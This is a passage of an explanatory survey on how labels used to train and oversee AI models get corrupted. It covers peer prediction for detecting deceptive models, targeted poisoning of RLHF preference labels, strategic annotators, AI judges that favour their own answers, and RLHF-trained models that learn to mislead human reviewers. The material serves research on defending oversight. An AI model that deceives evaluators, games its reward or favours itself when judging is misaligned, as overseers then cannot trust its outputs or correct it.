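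Qiu and colleagues argue that a well-informed answer helps predict a less informed one more than the reverse. A student who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but a wrong answer doesn't help much in predicting the correct one. The expert making the predictions doesn't have to be able to solve the problem.

### Undoing training in deception

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then tried to restore its accuracy without using any correct answers. Their 37,079 questions covered 85 subjects, from mathematics to law. Four copies of the original Llama model answered them, one of them instructed to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, a model about one-sixtieth of Llama's size.

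For each question, the researchers paired an answer that scored high with one that scored low. They trained the deceptive model on 120,000 such pairs to make high-scoring answers more likely. This recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than asking an AI judge to rate the answers directly, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

Three of the four copies that supplied the answers were honest, so an answer could have scored well just by resembling the majority. Qiu and colleagues checked for this effect in separate tests of how well the scores detect deception, some with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models and others with models from different families. The results followed a similar pattern. The pattern also held for a model that had learned to mislead people during ordinary RLHF, without anyone telling it to deceive. But they did not repeat the training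 experiment under these conditions.

### Weak experts and weak judges

The usual alternative is to have an AI model grade each answer, but a persuasive wrong answer can fool a weak judge. When deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge did worse than random guessing at telling honest answers from deceptive ones. Peer prediction got better at this as the size gap grew, and it still worked when the models were more than 100 times the expert's size.

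Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A capable juror can work out most of the case alone, so a witness makes little difference. A less capable juror relies on the witness, so honest testimony helps a lot and false testimony does a lot of harm. The scores for honest and deceptive answers therefore differ more when the expert is weak.

The advantage of small experts varies. When one copy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model answered honestly and another deceptively, an expert with 360 million parameters scored the honest copy higher on 80% of questions. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, an expert with half a billion parameters also did so on 80% of questions, but one with 3 billion did so on only 44%, which is worse than chance. A developer would need to test each expert on questions with known answers before relying on it.

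Peer prediction also measures honesty better than correctness. The correlation between an answer's score and whether it was right fell from 0.19 with an expert of half a billion parameters to slightly below zero with 3 billion and −0.16 with 7 billion. With AI judges, the correlation instead rose, reaching 0.24 at 7 billion parameters. Correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low, so the researchers also compared average scores with average accuracy across subjects. These correlations were about 0.8 for mathematics and biology, but close to zero for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge.

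### Deceptive majorities and coordinated lies

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if all the models and experts share the same starting beliefs about how one answer relates to another. When those beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if the pools of models and experts are large and drawn from the same population. If developers use the scores as training rewards, a model that has learned to answer honestly gains little or nothing by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs.

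The researchers acknowledge that these theorems cover deception by only one model at a time. They also show that no other equilibrium gives higher scores when beliefs are shared, but the proof assumes that each model's report depends only on its own honest answer. It would not cover models that coordinated on something else, as the inspectors did with serial numbers.

In an appendix, the researchers varied how many of four copies of Llama-3.1-8B were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the honest copies scored higher when one copy was deceptive. When two or three were deceptive, the deceptive copies scored higher, so training on those scores would have rewarded deception.

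A 360-million-parameter expert did better. Honest copies scored higher when one or two of the four were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were. When a single copy switched between honesty and deception while the others' answers stayed the same, honesty earned it a higher score on average, whatever the others were doing. This suggests that a large enough size gap can protect against a deceptive majority, at least for this pairing of models.

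The deceptive copies were told to give convincing false answers but had no way to agree on which ones. If they had all chosen the same false answer, each copy's answer would have made the others' much easier to predict, and their scores would probably have risen. Qiu and colleagues leave protection against such collusion to future research.

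## Corrupted and strategic preference labels in RLHF

To turn annotators' comparisons into scores, RLHF developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a reward r and assumes that annotators prefer answer A to answer B with probability

p = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

Only the gap between the two rewards matters, and rearranging the formula gives

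r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Training fits the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely. If annotators choose A over B 90% of the time, the reward gap between the two answers is ln 9, or about 2.2. If they choose A 99% of the time, the gap is 4.6, and if they split evenly, it is zero. The reward model therefore estimates how strongly people prefer an answer from how consistently they choose it, so an annotator can exaggerate a preference by choosing the same answer every time.

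Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, uses the same formula but trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. An answer's reward depends on how much more likely training has made it.

### Random and targeted flips

Suppose annotators press the wrong button on a random share e of comparisons. Both error rates in the earlier formula for recorded labels then equal e, so the recorded preference is

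(1 − 2e)p + e.

With p = 0.9 and e = 0.2, this comes to 0.74. The estimated reward gap is then ln(0.74 / 0.26) = 1.05, about half the true gap. But A still scores higher than B, as it would for any e below one half.

Flipped labels shrink large reward gaps more than small ones. With 20% of labels flipped, no recorded preference can exceed 80%, so no estimated gap can exceed 1.4. The gap for a 99% preference shrinks from 4.6 to 1.3, while the gap for a 60% preference shrinks only from 0.41 to 0.24. The reward model would still rank a dangerous answer below a clumsy one, but it would understate how much worse the dangerous answer is.

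In *Provably Robust DPO*, Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) adapted DPO to use the correction for random label errors described earlier. For a simple class of models, they proved that even with the correction, random flips multiply the upper limit on the model's error by about 1 / (1 − 2e), which is 1.7 when e is 20% and 5 when it is 40%. The limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so making up for the flips takes about 2.8 times as many comparisons at 20% and 25 times as many at 40%. The proof assumes that the developer knows e.

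Targeted flips of preference labels do more damage than untargeted ones, with fewer labels. For example, if 5,000 of a developer's 100,000 comparisons concern one company's painkiller, the company could pay the annotators who handle those 5,000 to reverse every one.

| | Honest labels | 20% flipped at random | Painkiller labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all labels flipped | 0% | 20% | 5% |
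| Recorded preference for the better painkiller answer | 90% | 74% | 10% |
| Estimated reward gap | 2.2 | 1.05 | −2.2 |

A reward model that can distinguish painkiller questions from others will learn the reversed preference on those questions and the correct one everywhere else. Correcting for random flips at the overall rate of 5% makes the error worse, because it changes the recorded 10% to (0.10 − 0.05) / 0.90, or 5.6%, which widens the estimated gap from −2.2 to −2.8.

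The developer could easily miss the problem. The reward model would agree with honest annotators on 86% of fresh comparisons instead of 90%. If the same paid annotators labeled the fresh comparisons, agreement would still be 90%.

### What robust training can guarantee

Robust methods drop the assumption that flips are random and instead assume a limit on how many there are. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, let an attacker inspect the whole dataset and change up to a share ε of the comparisons in any way, including the answers themselves. Their basic method has three steps:

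1. Fit a reward model to the comparisons.
2. Set aside the share ε that fits it worst, and refit it to the rest.
3. Repeat step 2 until the fit stops improving.

When the data are patchy, the method also works out which other reward models remain plausible and chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable of them.

How much error the attacker can still cause depends on what the comparisons cover. If they vary enough in every feature of the answers that could matter, the limit on the error is almost proportional to ε, the corrupted share. Under weaker conditions, the limit grows with the square root of ε or, for one version of the method, with the fourth root. Cutting the corrupted share from 4% to 1% would reduce the limit to about a quarter of its original size in the near-proportional case, a half with the square root and 71% with the fourth root. A square-root limit can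 stay large even when ε is small, since the square root of 1% is 10%.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, found the same pattern when several agents act at once, each with its own preferences. The error is nearly proportional to ε when the data cover everything, but grows with the square root of ε when the data cover only a stable outcome and departures from it by a single agent.

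Coverage matters because an attacker who controls 5% of the comparisons in the painkiller example controls all the direct evidence about the painkiller. Trimming the worst-fitting 5% helps if the reward model has learned from other subjects that annotators dislike misleading medical claims, because the reversed labels then fit poorly. If the model learns a separate rule for the painkiller, the reversed labels fit that rule as well as honest labels fit on other subjects. Trimming would then mostly discard honest annotators' minority choices, which make up about 10% of the data on every other subject.

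*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies a simple form of DPO in which reversing a comparison shifts each training step by a fixed amount. The amount depends only on how different the two answers are, so the developer can calculate it before training and without trusting the labels. The paper's defence either removes the K comparisons that could do the most damage if flipped or gives them less weight, without trying to identify which labels were flipped.

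Yang and colleagues tested this on 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset, after flipping 30% of them. They measured how far the resulting model's choices had moved from those of a model trained on the clean labels, with zero meaning no difference. When the attack flipped the comparisons with the most potential for damage, the distance was 0.155 for ordinary DPO, 0.018 for the removal method and 0.064 for the weighting method. That attack suits the removal method, which is designed to remove the highest-impact comparisons. In a test against an attack designed to push the model towards a chosen target, the researchers also penalised large departures from the starting model, and removal reduced the distance only from 0.130 to 0.118.

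Yang and colleagues describe 30% as a stress test. In experiments with fewer flips, the loss of good data could outweigh the benefit of the defence. The guarantee also fails if the developer underestimates K, and the theory doesn't yet cover full language models. In the painkiller case, removal might delete most of the comparisons about the drug, because an answer that promotes it probably differs sharply from one that warns about it. The developer would then have little evidence about the painkiller, though that is better than having false evidence.

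A related method works while labels are still coming in. In Ni and Lai's *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), an attacker sees each honest label and may flip up to C labels in total. The algorithm weights each comparison before receiving its label, giving less weight to comparisons about which it has little other evidence. This stops a single flip from settling a question that few other labels address. The upper bound on total loss has one part for ordinary uncertainty, which grows with the square root of the number of rounds, and another proportional to C. The average loss per round therefore tends to zero if C stays fixed, but may not if the attacker can flip a constant share of labels.

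Ni and Lai also show that corruption matters more to a developer who cares about rare bad outcomes. If the aim is to improve the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, the part of the limit due to ordinary uncertainty grows by a factor of about 4.5, but the part due to flipped labels grows by a factor of 20, because an attacker can concentrate the flips on those outcomes.

All these methods need an upper limit on the number of bad labels, and the developer can't work one out from the labels alone. Trusted annotators could relabel a random sample of the comparisons, but a sample of 200 would include only about ten on the painkiller. As with the favoured brokers, the developer would have to sample each sensitive subject separately.

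### Annotators who want to steer the model

An annotator who means no harm may still misreport her preferences to get the model to behave the way she likes. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic agents once they understand how the developer combines their answers. It cites a finding by Siththaranjan and colleagues that ordinary RLHF can act like a Borda count, in which an option earns points for every option ranked below it. Under a Borda count, a voter can help her favourite by ranking its strongest rival last.

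*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that estimate each annotator's rewards separately and then combine them. One of its examples has two annotators and two styles of answer. Suppose the first annotator cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth. A balanced style scores 0.5 on both, and a curt style scores 0.75 on brevity and zero on warmth. If both annotators are honest, the developer chooses the balanced style, because its total value is 1 and the curt style's is 0.75.

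The first annotator can do better by pretending to dislike warmth as much as she likes brevity. The balanced style then seems worth nothing to her, and its apparent total falls to 0.5. The developer chooses the curt style, which raises the first annotator's real benefit from 0.5 to 0.75 and reduces the second's to zero.

A single annotator can cause much more harm than this. Suppose nine of ten annotators value accuracy with strength 1, and the method caps the strength of any preference at 9. The tenth cares only about a slight difference in tone. Answer A scores 0.99 on accuracy. Answer B scores zero on accuracy, 0.1 on tone and 0.995 on emoji, which nobody cares about. The true totals are 8.91 for A and 0.1 for B. If the tenth annotator claims to value emoji with strength 9, B's apparent total rises to 8.96, just above A's. The developer chooses B, and the true value to the group falls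 by about 99%. The annotator can make this claim just by choosing the answer with more emoji nearly every time.

### Why a strategyproof rule can be costly

A developer could look for a strategyproof rule, under which no annotator gains by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any such rule with k annotators achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total value in the worst case. With ten annotators, the limit is 10%, and collecting more comparisons doesn't raise it.

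Their proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s. The theorem concerns elections in which at least three candidates can win. It shows that the only strategyproof rule without a lottery is a dictatorship, which always elects one particular voter's favourite. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Turn any election into an RLHF problem by treating each candidate as a possible answer and each voter as an annotator. An annotator's first choice is worth 1 to her, her second choice almost 1, and the rest almost nothing.
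2. Let the RLHF method choose an answer, and declare the matching candidate the winner. If the method is strategyproof, so is this way of running elections.
3. By the theorem, the method must either obey one annotator or choose between the same two answers every time.
4. If it obeys one annotator, consider a case in which her favourite is everyone else's last choice and her second choice is everyone else's favourite. The method picks an answer worth about 1 in total, when another is worth almost k.
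5. If it only ever considers two answers, consider a case in which both are almost worthless to everybody.

Lotteries have the same problem, because a later theorem by Gibbard shows that a strategyproof lottery must mix rules of these two kinds. If every annotator has a different favourite but all share a second choice, the lottery will almost never pick that second choice, which is worth almost k.

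This is a worst case that assumes annotators could have any ranking of the answers. A developer who knows more about what people want, or what the model can do, may be able to rule out such cases.

### Taking the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a rule that does this, called the pessimistic median. It first estimates the weight each annotator puts on each feature, such as brevity, with a margin of error. It then takes the median weight for each feature across annotators. Because the median is also uncertain, the rule scores each possible behaviour by the lowest value the margins of error allow, and chooses the behaviour with the highest score.

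Using the median of annotators' weights instead of the average removes the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose five annotators put weights of −1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 2 on brevity. The average and the median are both 0.5. If the last annotator claims a weight of 100, the average rises to 20.1 but the median stays at 0.5. She can move the median only by reporting a weight below 0.5, which would move it further from what she wants.

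The rule avoids the 1/k limit by making extra assumptions. Annotators' rewards must be weighted sums of known features, and the model must be able to adjust each feature independently, for example by making an answer briefer without making it less warm. The two-style example violates this second condition because briefer answers are always less warm. When the condition holds and the weights are known exactly, the model moves each feature as far as possible in the direction set by the median. An annotator then gains nothing by lying about one feature to influence another.

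In practice, the developer has to estimate the weights from a limited number of comparisons, and estimation errors can let annotators gain from small lies. The possible gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per annotator, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. These have to cover every behaviour that a lie could bring about, not just the best one.

The third assumption is that the median weight is close to the average weight. Kleine Buening and colleagues treat annotators' preferences as random draws from one distribution and argue that the median and average converge as the number of annotators grows. This is true if the distribution is symmetric, but not if a minority feels much more strongly than the majority. Suppose six of ten annotators find safety warnings slightly annoying (a weight of −0.1) and four badly need them (a weight of 5). The average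 weight is 1.94, but the median is −0.1, so the model drops the warnings.

Adding annotators also means that each one must make more comparisons to keep the estimation error from growing. Going from 10 to 40 annotators halves the part of the error limit that comes from using a median, but quadruples the part that comes from estimation. Keeping the estimation part constant would take 16 times as many comparisons from each annotator, or 64 times as many in total.

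### Strategyproof classification and pooled votes

The idea of giving up information about strength in exchange for honesty predates RLHF. Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein developed it for yes-or-no labels under the name strategyproof classification. In a simple version, three moderators each label 100 posts of a certain kind, and a company must then block or allow all such posts. Two moderators would block 60 of their posts, and the third would block none. Their honest labels total 120 for blocking and 180 for allowing. But if one of the first two labels all 100 of her posts "block", the count becomes 160 to 140, and she gets the policy she prefers for most of her posts.

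The company can prevent this by giving each moderator a single vote for the policy that fits most of her labels. Blocking then wins two votes to one, and exaggeration no longer has any effect. But the outcome is less accurate, because blocking contradicts 180 of the 300 honest labels, while allowing would contradict only 120.

However, if every moderator labels the same number of posts, the winning policy makes at most three times as many errors as the alternative. At least half of all labels come from moderators who voted for the winner, and at least half of those moderators' labels support it, so the winner agrees with at least a quarter of all labels. It therefore contradicts at most three-quarters of them, while the alternative contradicts at least a quarter.

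Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, extend this line of work to language models. Like Kleine Buening and colleagues, they assume that annotators' rewards are weighted sums of known features. They show that it is strategyproof to settle each question by a vote that counts only which answer each annotator prefers, or to draw one annotator at random and follow that person's choice. A developer doesn't have to hold the lottery each time, because a single model that answers with suitable probabilities can have at least approximately the same average effect on everyone.

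They also found that ordinary RLHF already comes close to this if the developer pools all the labels without tracking who gave them. On average, such a model acts as if it answered each question by picking an annotator at random and copying that person's choice. Because each label counts as one vote, no annotator can take over by claiming an enormous preference, as the one who pretended to love emoji did. Annotators who always choose the answer they like better gain nothing by lying, but those who waver can gain by exaggerating. For example, someone who honestly prefers the brief answer 60% of the time would get more brevity by choosing it every time.

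This result is compatible with the Borda finding because the result applies to a model that chooses between two answers according to the learned probabilities. If the developer instead trains the model to give the highest-scoring answer out of many, labelers can again benefit from ranking a strong rival to their preferred answer lower than they think it deserves.

The result also assumes that annotators can't change how much weight they have on each question. If they can choose their own tasks, a group could take most of the painkiller comparisons and decide the outcome on that subject. A group could also register extra accounts to gain votes on every subject. Assigning comparisons at random would prevent the first tactic but not the second.

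Counting votes without considering how strongly people hold their preferences can badly hurt a minority with an urgent need, like the four annotators who want safety warnings. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss from any random-annotator rule has no upper limit in such cases. But when they applied the rule to four sets of real choices, including 2,387 people's preferences between AI answers, the rule lost only a limited fraction of the best possible value. Some of those people were still worse off than if the model had chosen at random. A developer can guarantee everyone a minimum by accepting a lower average, but people could then gain by overstating how much a behaviour harms them.

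None of these rules deals with bribery. A strategyproof rule gives annotators a reason to reveal what they want the model to do, but an annotator paid by the painkiller company wants the model to recommend the painkiller, so she has no need to lie. Strategyproofness also doesn't rule out gains for a group of annotators who misreport together. Paying annotators according to their peer-prediction scores is an alternative, but coordination among annotators is a problem there too.

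### What makes a preference label corrupt

Whether the annotators who dislike warnings have given wrong labels depends on what the developer wanted from them. Coyne's three interpretations of annotation imply different tests for whether a label is wrong.

| What annotators do | When a label is wrong | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | The designers would have chosen differently | Comparison with the designers' own labels |
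| Give evidence about facts | It favours the less accurate answer | Agreement among qualified annotators |
| Give evidence about a community's views | It misrepresents what members think | A representative sample |
| Decide with authority | The annotator had no standing to decide, or sold the decision | Random selection from the public |

Coyne places OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project in the first row. Its researchers wrote the instructions, answered questions about difficult cases in a chat room, and tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. On this interpretation, an annotator who steers the model towards her own preferences corrupts the labels even if those preferences are sincere, and the designers can overrule her without further justification.

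Anthropic's 2022 work on helpful and harmless assistants let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, and didn't filter annotators by agreement. Disagreement may be a sign of error on questions of fact, but on questions about a community's standards, such as whether a joke is offensive, it may accurately reflect a divided community. In that case, the developer should keep the percentage of annotators who chose each label instead of recording only the majority's choice.

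On the authority interpretation, annotators resemble a small legislature chosen at random from the public. Their choices can settle a question that has no correct answer, so comparing them with the designers' labels makes no sense. An annotator may even vote in her own interest, as citizens often do, but she may not sell her vote or vote twice.

These differences affect which of the earlier remedies a developer can use. When annotators extend the designers' judgment or report facts, the developer can check a sample of their labels against trusted ones, which exist at least in principle. No such labels exist when annotators have authority, so the developer has to rely on how it selects annotators, how it assigns questions to them, and a way of combining their choices that doesn't reward misreporting.

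Coyne warns against mixing the interpretations by accident. A developer who wants to learn a community's standards, but dismisses annotators who disagree with the designers, will learn the designers' standards instead and may present them as the community's. He recommends different procedures for different kinds of question. Designers could decide on tone, qualified people could judge a medicine's dosage, and a representative group could decide how a model handles political controversy.

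Standard methods blur these distinctions because they assume one right answer. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the usual preference model assumes all annotators share a single underlying preference. Some researchers give each annotator a reliability score, which is higher the more closely that person's choices follow the shared rewards. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates reliability and the "true" preference together, much as the Dawid-Skene method does, and explicitly assumes that a true preference exists.

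When there is no single correct answer, a method that assumes one can count people's votes as evidence against the answers they prefer. Suppose seven of ten annotators nearly always prefer blunt answers and three nearly always prefer gentle ones. The method will settle on blunt answers as correct and might estimate that the other three annotators are right only 10% of the time. In the Dawid-Skene method, a vote for the gentle answer from one of those three then multiplies the odds in favour of the blunt answer by nine. That would be sensible if the three were saboteurs, but their labels would look the same if they simply had different tastes.

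Some labels may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often produce an answer on the spot when they have no settled opinion, especially on questions of value. In two RLHF datasets, they found that annotators' inconsistencies leaned in particular directions, so they wouldn't average out as random errors would. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

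A filter for inconsistency may remove many uninformative answers, but it does not detect bribery. An annotator paid to favour one painkiller can give the same answer every time, and so would pass the filter more easily than an honest annotator who finds the question hard.

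## AI models that label data for their own oversight

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so AI developers now get many of their labels from AI models. A model can compare answers in place of an RLHF annotator, grade another model's work on a benchmark, or label transcripts as safe or unsafe to train a monitor. A model in this role is usually called an AI judge, and its preferences are called AI feedback.

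An overseen model can shape the labels used to train its monitor or reward model in three ways. It can label its own work, or a closely related model can do so, such as another version from the same developer. It can also produce answers that persuade a human labeler to approve its mistakes.

All of this can happen without intent. There is good evidence that AI judges have unintended biases and that training can teach a model to exploit a labeler's weaknesses. Evidence of deliberate deception comes mostly from models that researchers instructed or trained to deceive.

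### Judges that prefer their own answers

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery and colleagues found that AI judges could recognise their own news summaries and tended to favour them, and that the two were correlated.

A model that prefers its own answer may be right, so *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) compares how different models ranked the same answer. Eight current models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family, answered 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model then saw all eight answers to each question in random order, without being told which model wrote which, and ranked them. A model's bias is the average position that the other seven models gave its answer, minus the position it gave that answer itself.

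All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 positions out of a possible seven. We can work out where three of them placed themselves from the study's average ranks and win rates:

| Judge | Position given by the other judges | Position given by itself | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.3 |

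Opus ranked its own answers above 99% of competing answers, but the other judges also ranked Opus's answers best, so counting how often a judge picks itself would not by itself show bias. The bias also appeared when the models judged simulated conversations with patients, though it was about half as large.

Hiding the authors' names from the judges did not reduce the bias. On 200 of the questions, the average bias was 1.24 positions with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. The judges may be responding to style, or to assumptions about medicine that also appear in the answer. For example, a model that lacks information about a dangerous drug interaction will leave out the warning, and will also not penalize an answer that leaves it out.

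Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study doesn't show which judges were right. But such a bias would affect training. If a judge picks its own model's answer 70% of the time when both answers are equally good, then under the Bradley-Terry formula the reward model learns a gap of ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85, in favour of whatever distinguishes that model's answers. The next model then learns to produce more of it.

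### Self-preference or uncertainty

Some apparent self-preference may be confusion. A judge that got a question wrong probably finds it hard, so it may also struggle to recognise the right answer and choose its own wrong one by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. A confused judge should choose the other model's wrong answer about as often as its own.

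On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62%. It gave other models' wrong answers about 43%, so only 19 of the 62 points reflected a preference for itself. Across repeats of four earlier studies, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after accounting for this baseline. On Panickssery and colleagues' news summaries, GPT-4 was 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's.

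This is a serious correction to the early findings, but confusion can't fully explain the newer ones. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would put its own at 4.5 on average. Random ranking could therefore account for the small bias of Qwen 3.8 27B, whose answers the other judges ranked near the bottom. It can't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers 1.7 on average when the others ranked them 4.7. Roytburg and colleagues also tested older models and found that self-preference was more likely to remain after the correction in larger ones.

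False labels caused by self-preference need a different remedy from those caused by confusion. An unrelated judge of the same ability would help with self-preference but not with confusion, which requires a more capable judge or a question that is easier to check.

Breaking a judgment into specific yes-or-no criteria only partly reduces a model's bias toward itself. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, the small model Gemma-4B overrated itself by nearly 11 points, while the Llama models showed no strong preference for themselves. The bias was comparatively low on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify than most.

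### Related models as labelers

A developer who doesn't want a model to judge itself can use a different model as the judge, but the two may be related. One may have been trained on the other's output, or both may belong to the same model family. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a judge evaluates a model trained on data the judge generated.

In one experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answered 30,000 prompts, and a separate copy of a small model was trained on each set of answers. These students differed only in their teacher. The teachers then judged contests between the students. For example, if a student wins 60% of contests judged by its own teacher and 40% of those judged by the rival's teacher, its average win rate is 50%, and having its own teacher as judge raised its win rate by 20% relative to that average.

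With GPT-4o and Gemini as the teachers, this figure was 24% for students based on Mistral-7B and 28% for students based on Qwen-2.5-14B. With GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero, so the bias depends on the pair of teachers. The bias grew with the share of the student's training data that came from the judge, and it was worst on subjective questions. Model developers often don't disclose their training data, so someone choosing a judge may be unable to tell that its outputs were used to train the model it will judge.

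Judges also seem to favour models from their own family. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) studied judges that can process images as well as text. When models built on Qwen judged one another, the judge was biased in the other model's favour in nine of the 12 pairings. In Ansari and colleagues' study, judges moved their family's two answers up by 1.27 positions, but one of the two was always the judge's own, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of family.

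### Models that make the same mistakes

Even models from different developers may be poor checks on each other if they make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures this similarity by how much more two models agree than their accuracies would explain, an approach similar to the one Song and colleagues used to measure copying between workers. The measure also accounts for each model's confidence and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

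Goel and colleagues asked nine AI judges to mark 39 models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. The judge overrated both models, but it overrated the Qwen model by enough to rank it above the more accurate Llama model.

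The researchers then compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same, and also found that errors were more strongly correlated between models that shared a developer or underlying architecture.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 usually found among human forecasters. This gives a panel of the three models a design effect of 1 + 2 × 0.77 = 2.54, making it equivalent to about 1.2 independent models. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 would be equivalent to about 2.1 independent people. The result may not carry over to labeling, since models may share fewer errors when the evidence is in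 front of them. A developer who adds judges from other companies should measure how often they are wrong on the same items before treating their opinions as independent.

Similarity may also limit what a model can learn from another model's labels. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones that had already been trained on the task. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the smaller models' 79.2%. They gained most on tasks where the two models had initially made different mistakes, probably because the labels then contained more information that was new to the larger model. The study doesn't prove that similarity caused either result, since nobody has a good way to make a model less similar without also changing its ability.

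### Persuading the human labeler

In RLHF, human annotators may approve a wrong answer because it looks right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured whether models learn to exploit this.

The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters with ordinary RLHF methods. For the passage task, they tried a reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments and a general one trained on people's preferences between chatbots. For the programming task, they imitated a hurried reviewer by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests.

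Thirty-five experienced readers and ten programming students then judged answers from before and after RLHF, without knowing which version of the model had written them. The readers had three minutes for each answer and the students had ten, and both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| | Passages, specific reward | Passages, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
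| Wrong answers approved before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers approved after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| All judgments that were wrong, before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| All judgments that were wrong, after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. With the specific reward, the readers were wrong more than half the time. They hadn't become careless, because they used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

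The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One program passed every test the student wrote but only 27% of the full set. An earlier program for the same problem had passed 58% of the full set but often failed the student's first test.

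Nobody told the models to mislead people, but they learned this exploitation because training rewarded misleading answers. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem. The size of the effect could differ for today's much larger models or for reviewers with more time.

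### Learning from a reward the model can corrupt

If a model's behaviour can alter the reward it learns from, improving the training may only make the model better at altering that reward. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) analysed this problem in general terms in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They distinguish the true reward, which reflects what the designers want, from the observed reward, which is the only reward the learner receives.

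One of their examples is a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum. The robot can't tell whether the sensor is broken or its owner really wants it in the shower. Everitt and colleagues prove that no way of learning solves this without some assumption about how rewards become corrupted. The proof matches each possible world with a mirror image:

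1. Take any world, with true rewards between 0 and 1. In its mirror image, a situation worth 0.8 is worth 0.2, and so on, but the corruption also differs so that the observed rewards are exactly the same.
2. The robot sees the same things in both worlds, so it behaves in the same way.
3. Over 100 steps, its true rewards in the two worlds must therefore add up to 100. If it earns 80 in one, it earns 20 in the other.
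4. If the best possible total is 100 in each world and the worst is zero, the robot falls short by 20 in one world and by 80 in the other. The best it can guarantee is to fall short by 50 in both.

The argument resembles the one about two ports with identical records, except that the robot also chooses what to do next. Allowing only a few corrupt situations doesn't solve the problem, because a corrupt situation may be the one that looks best. A robot that settles there can lose nearly everything, even if it knows that some rewards are false.

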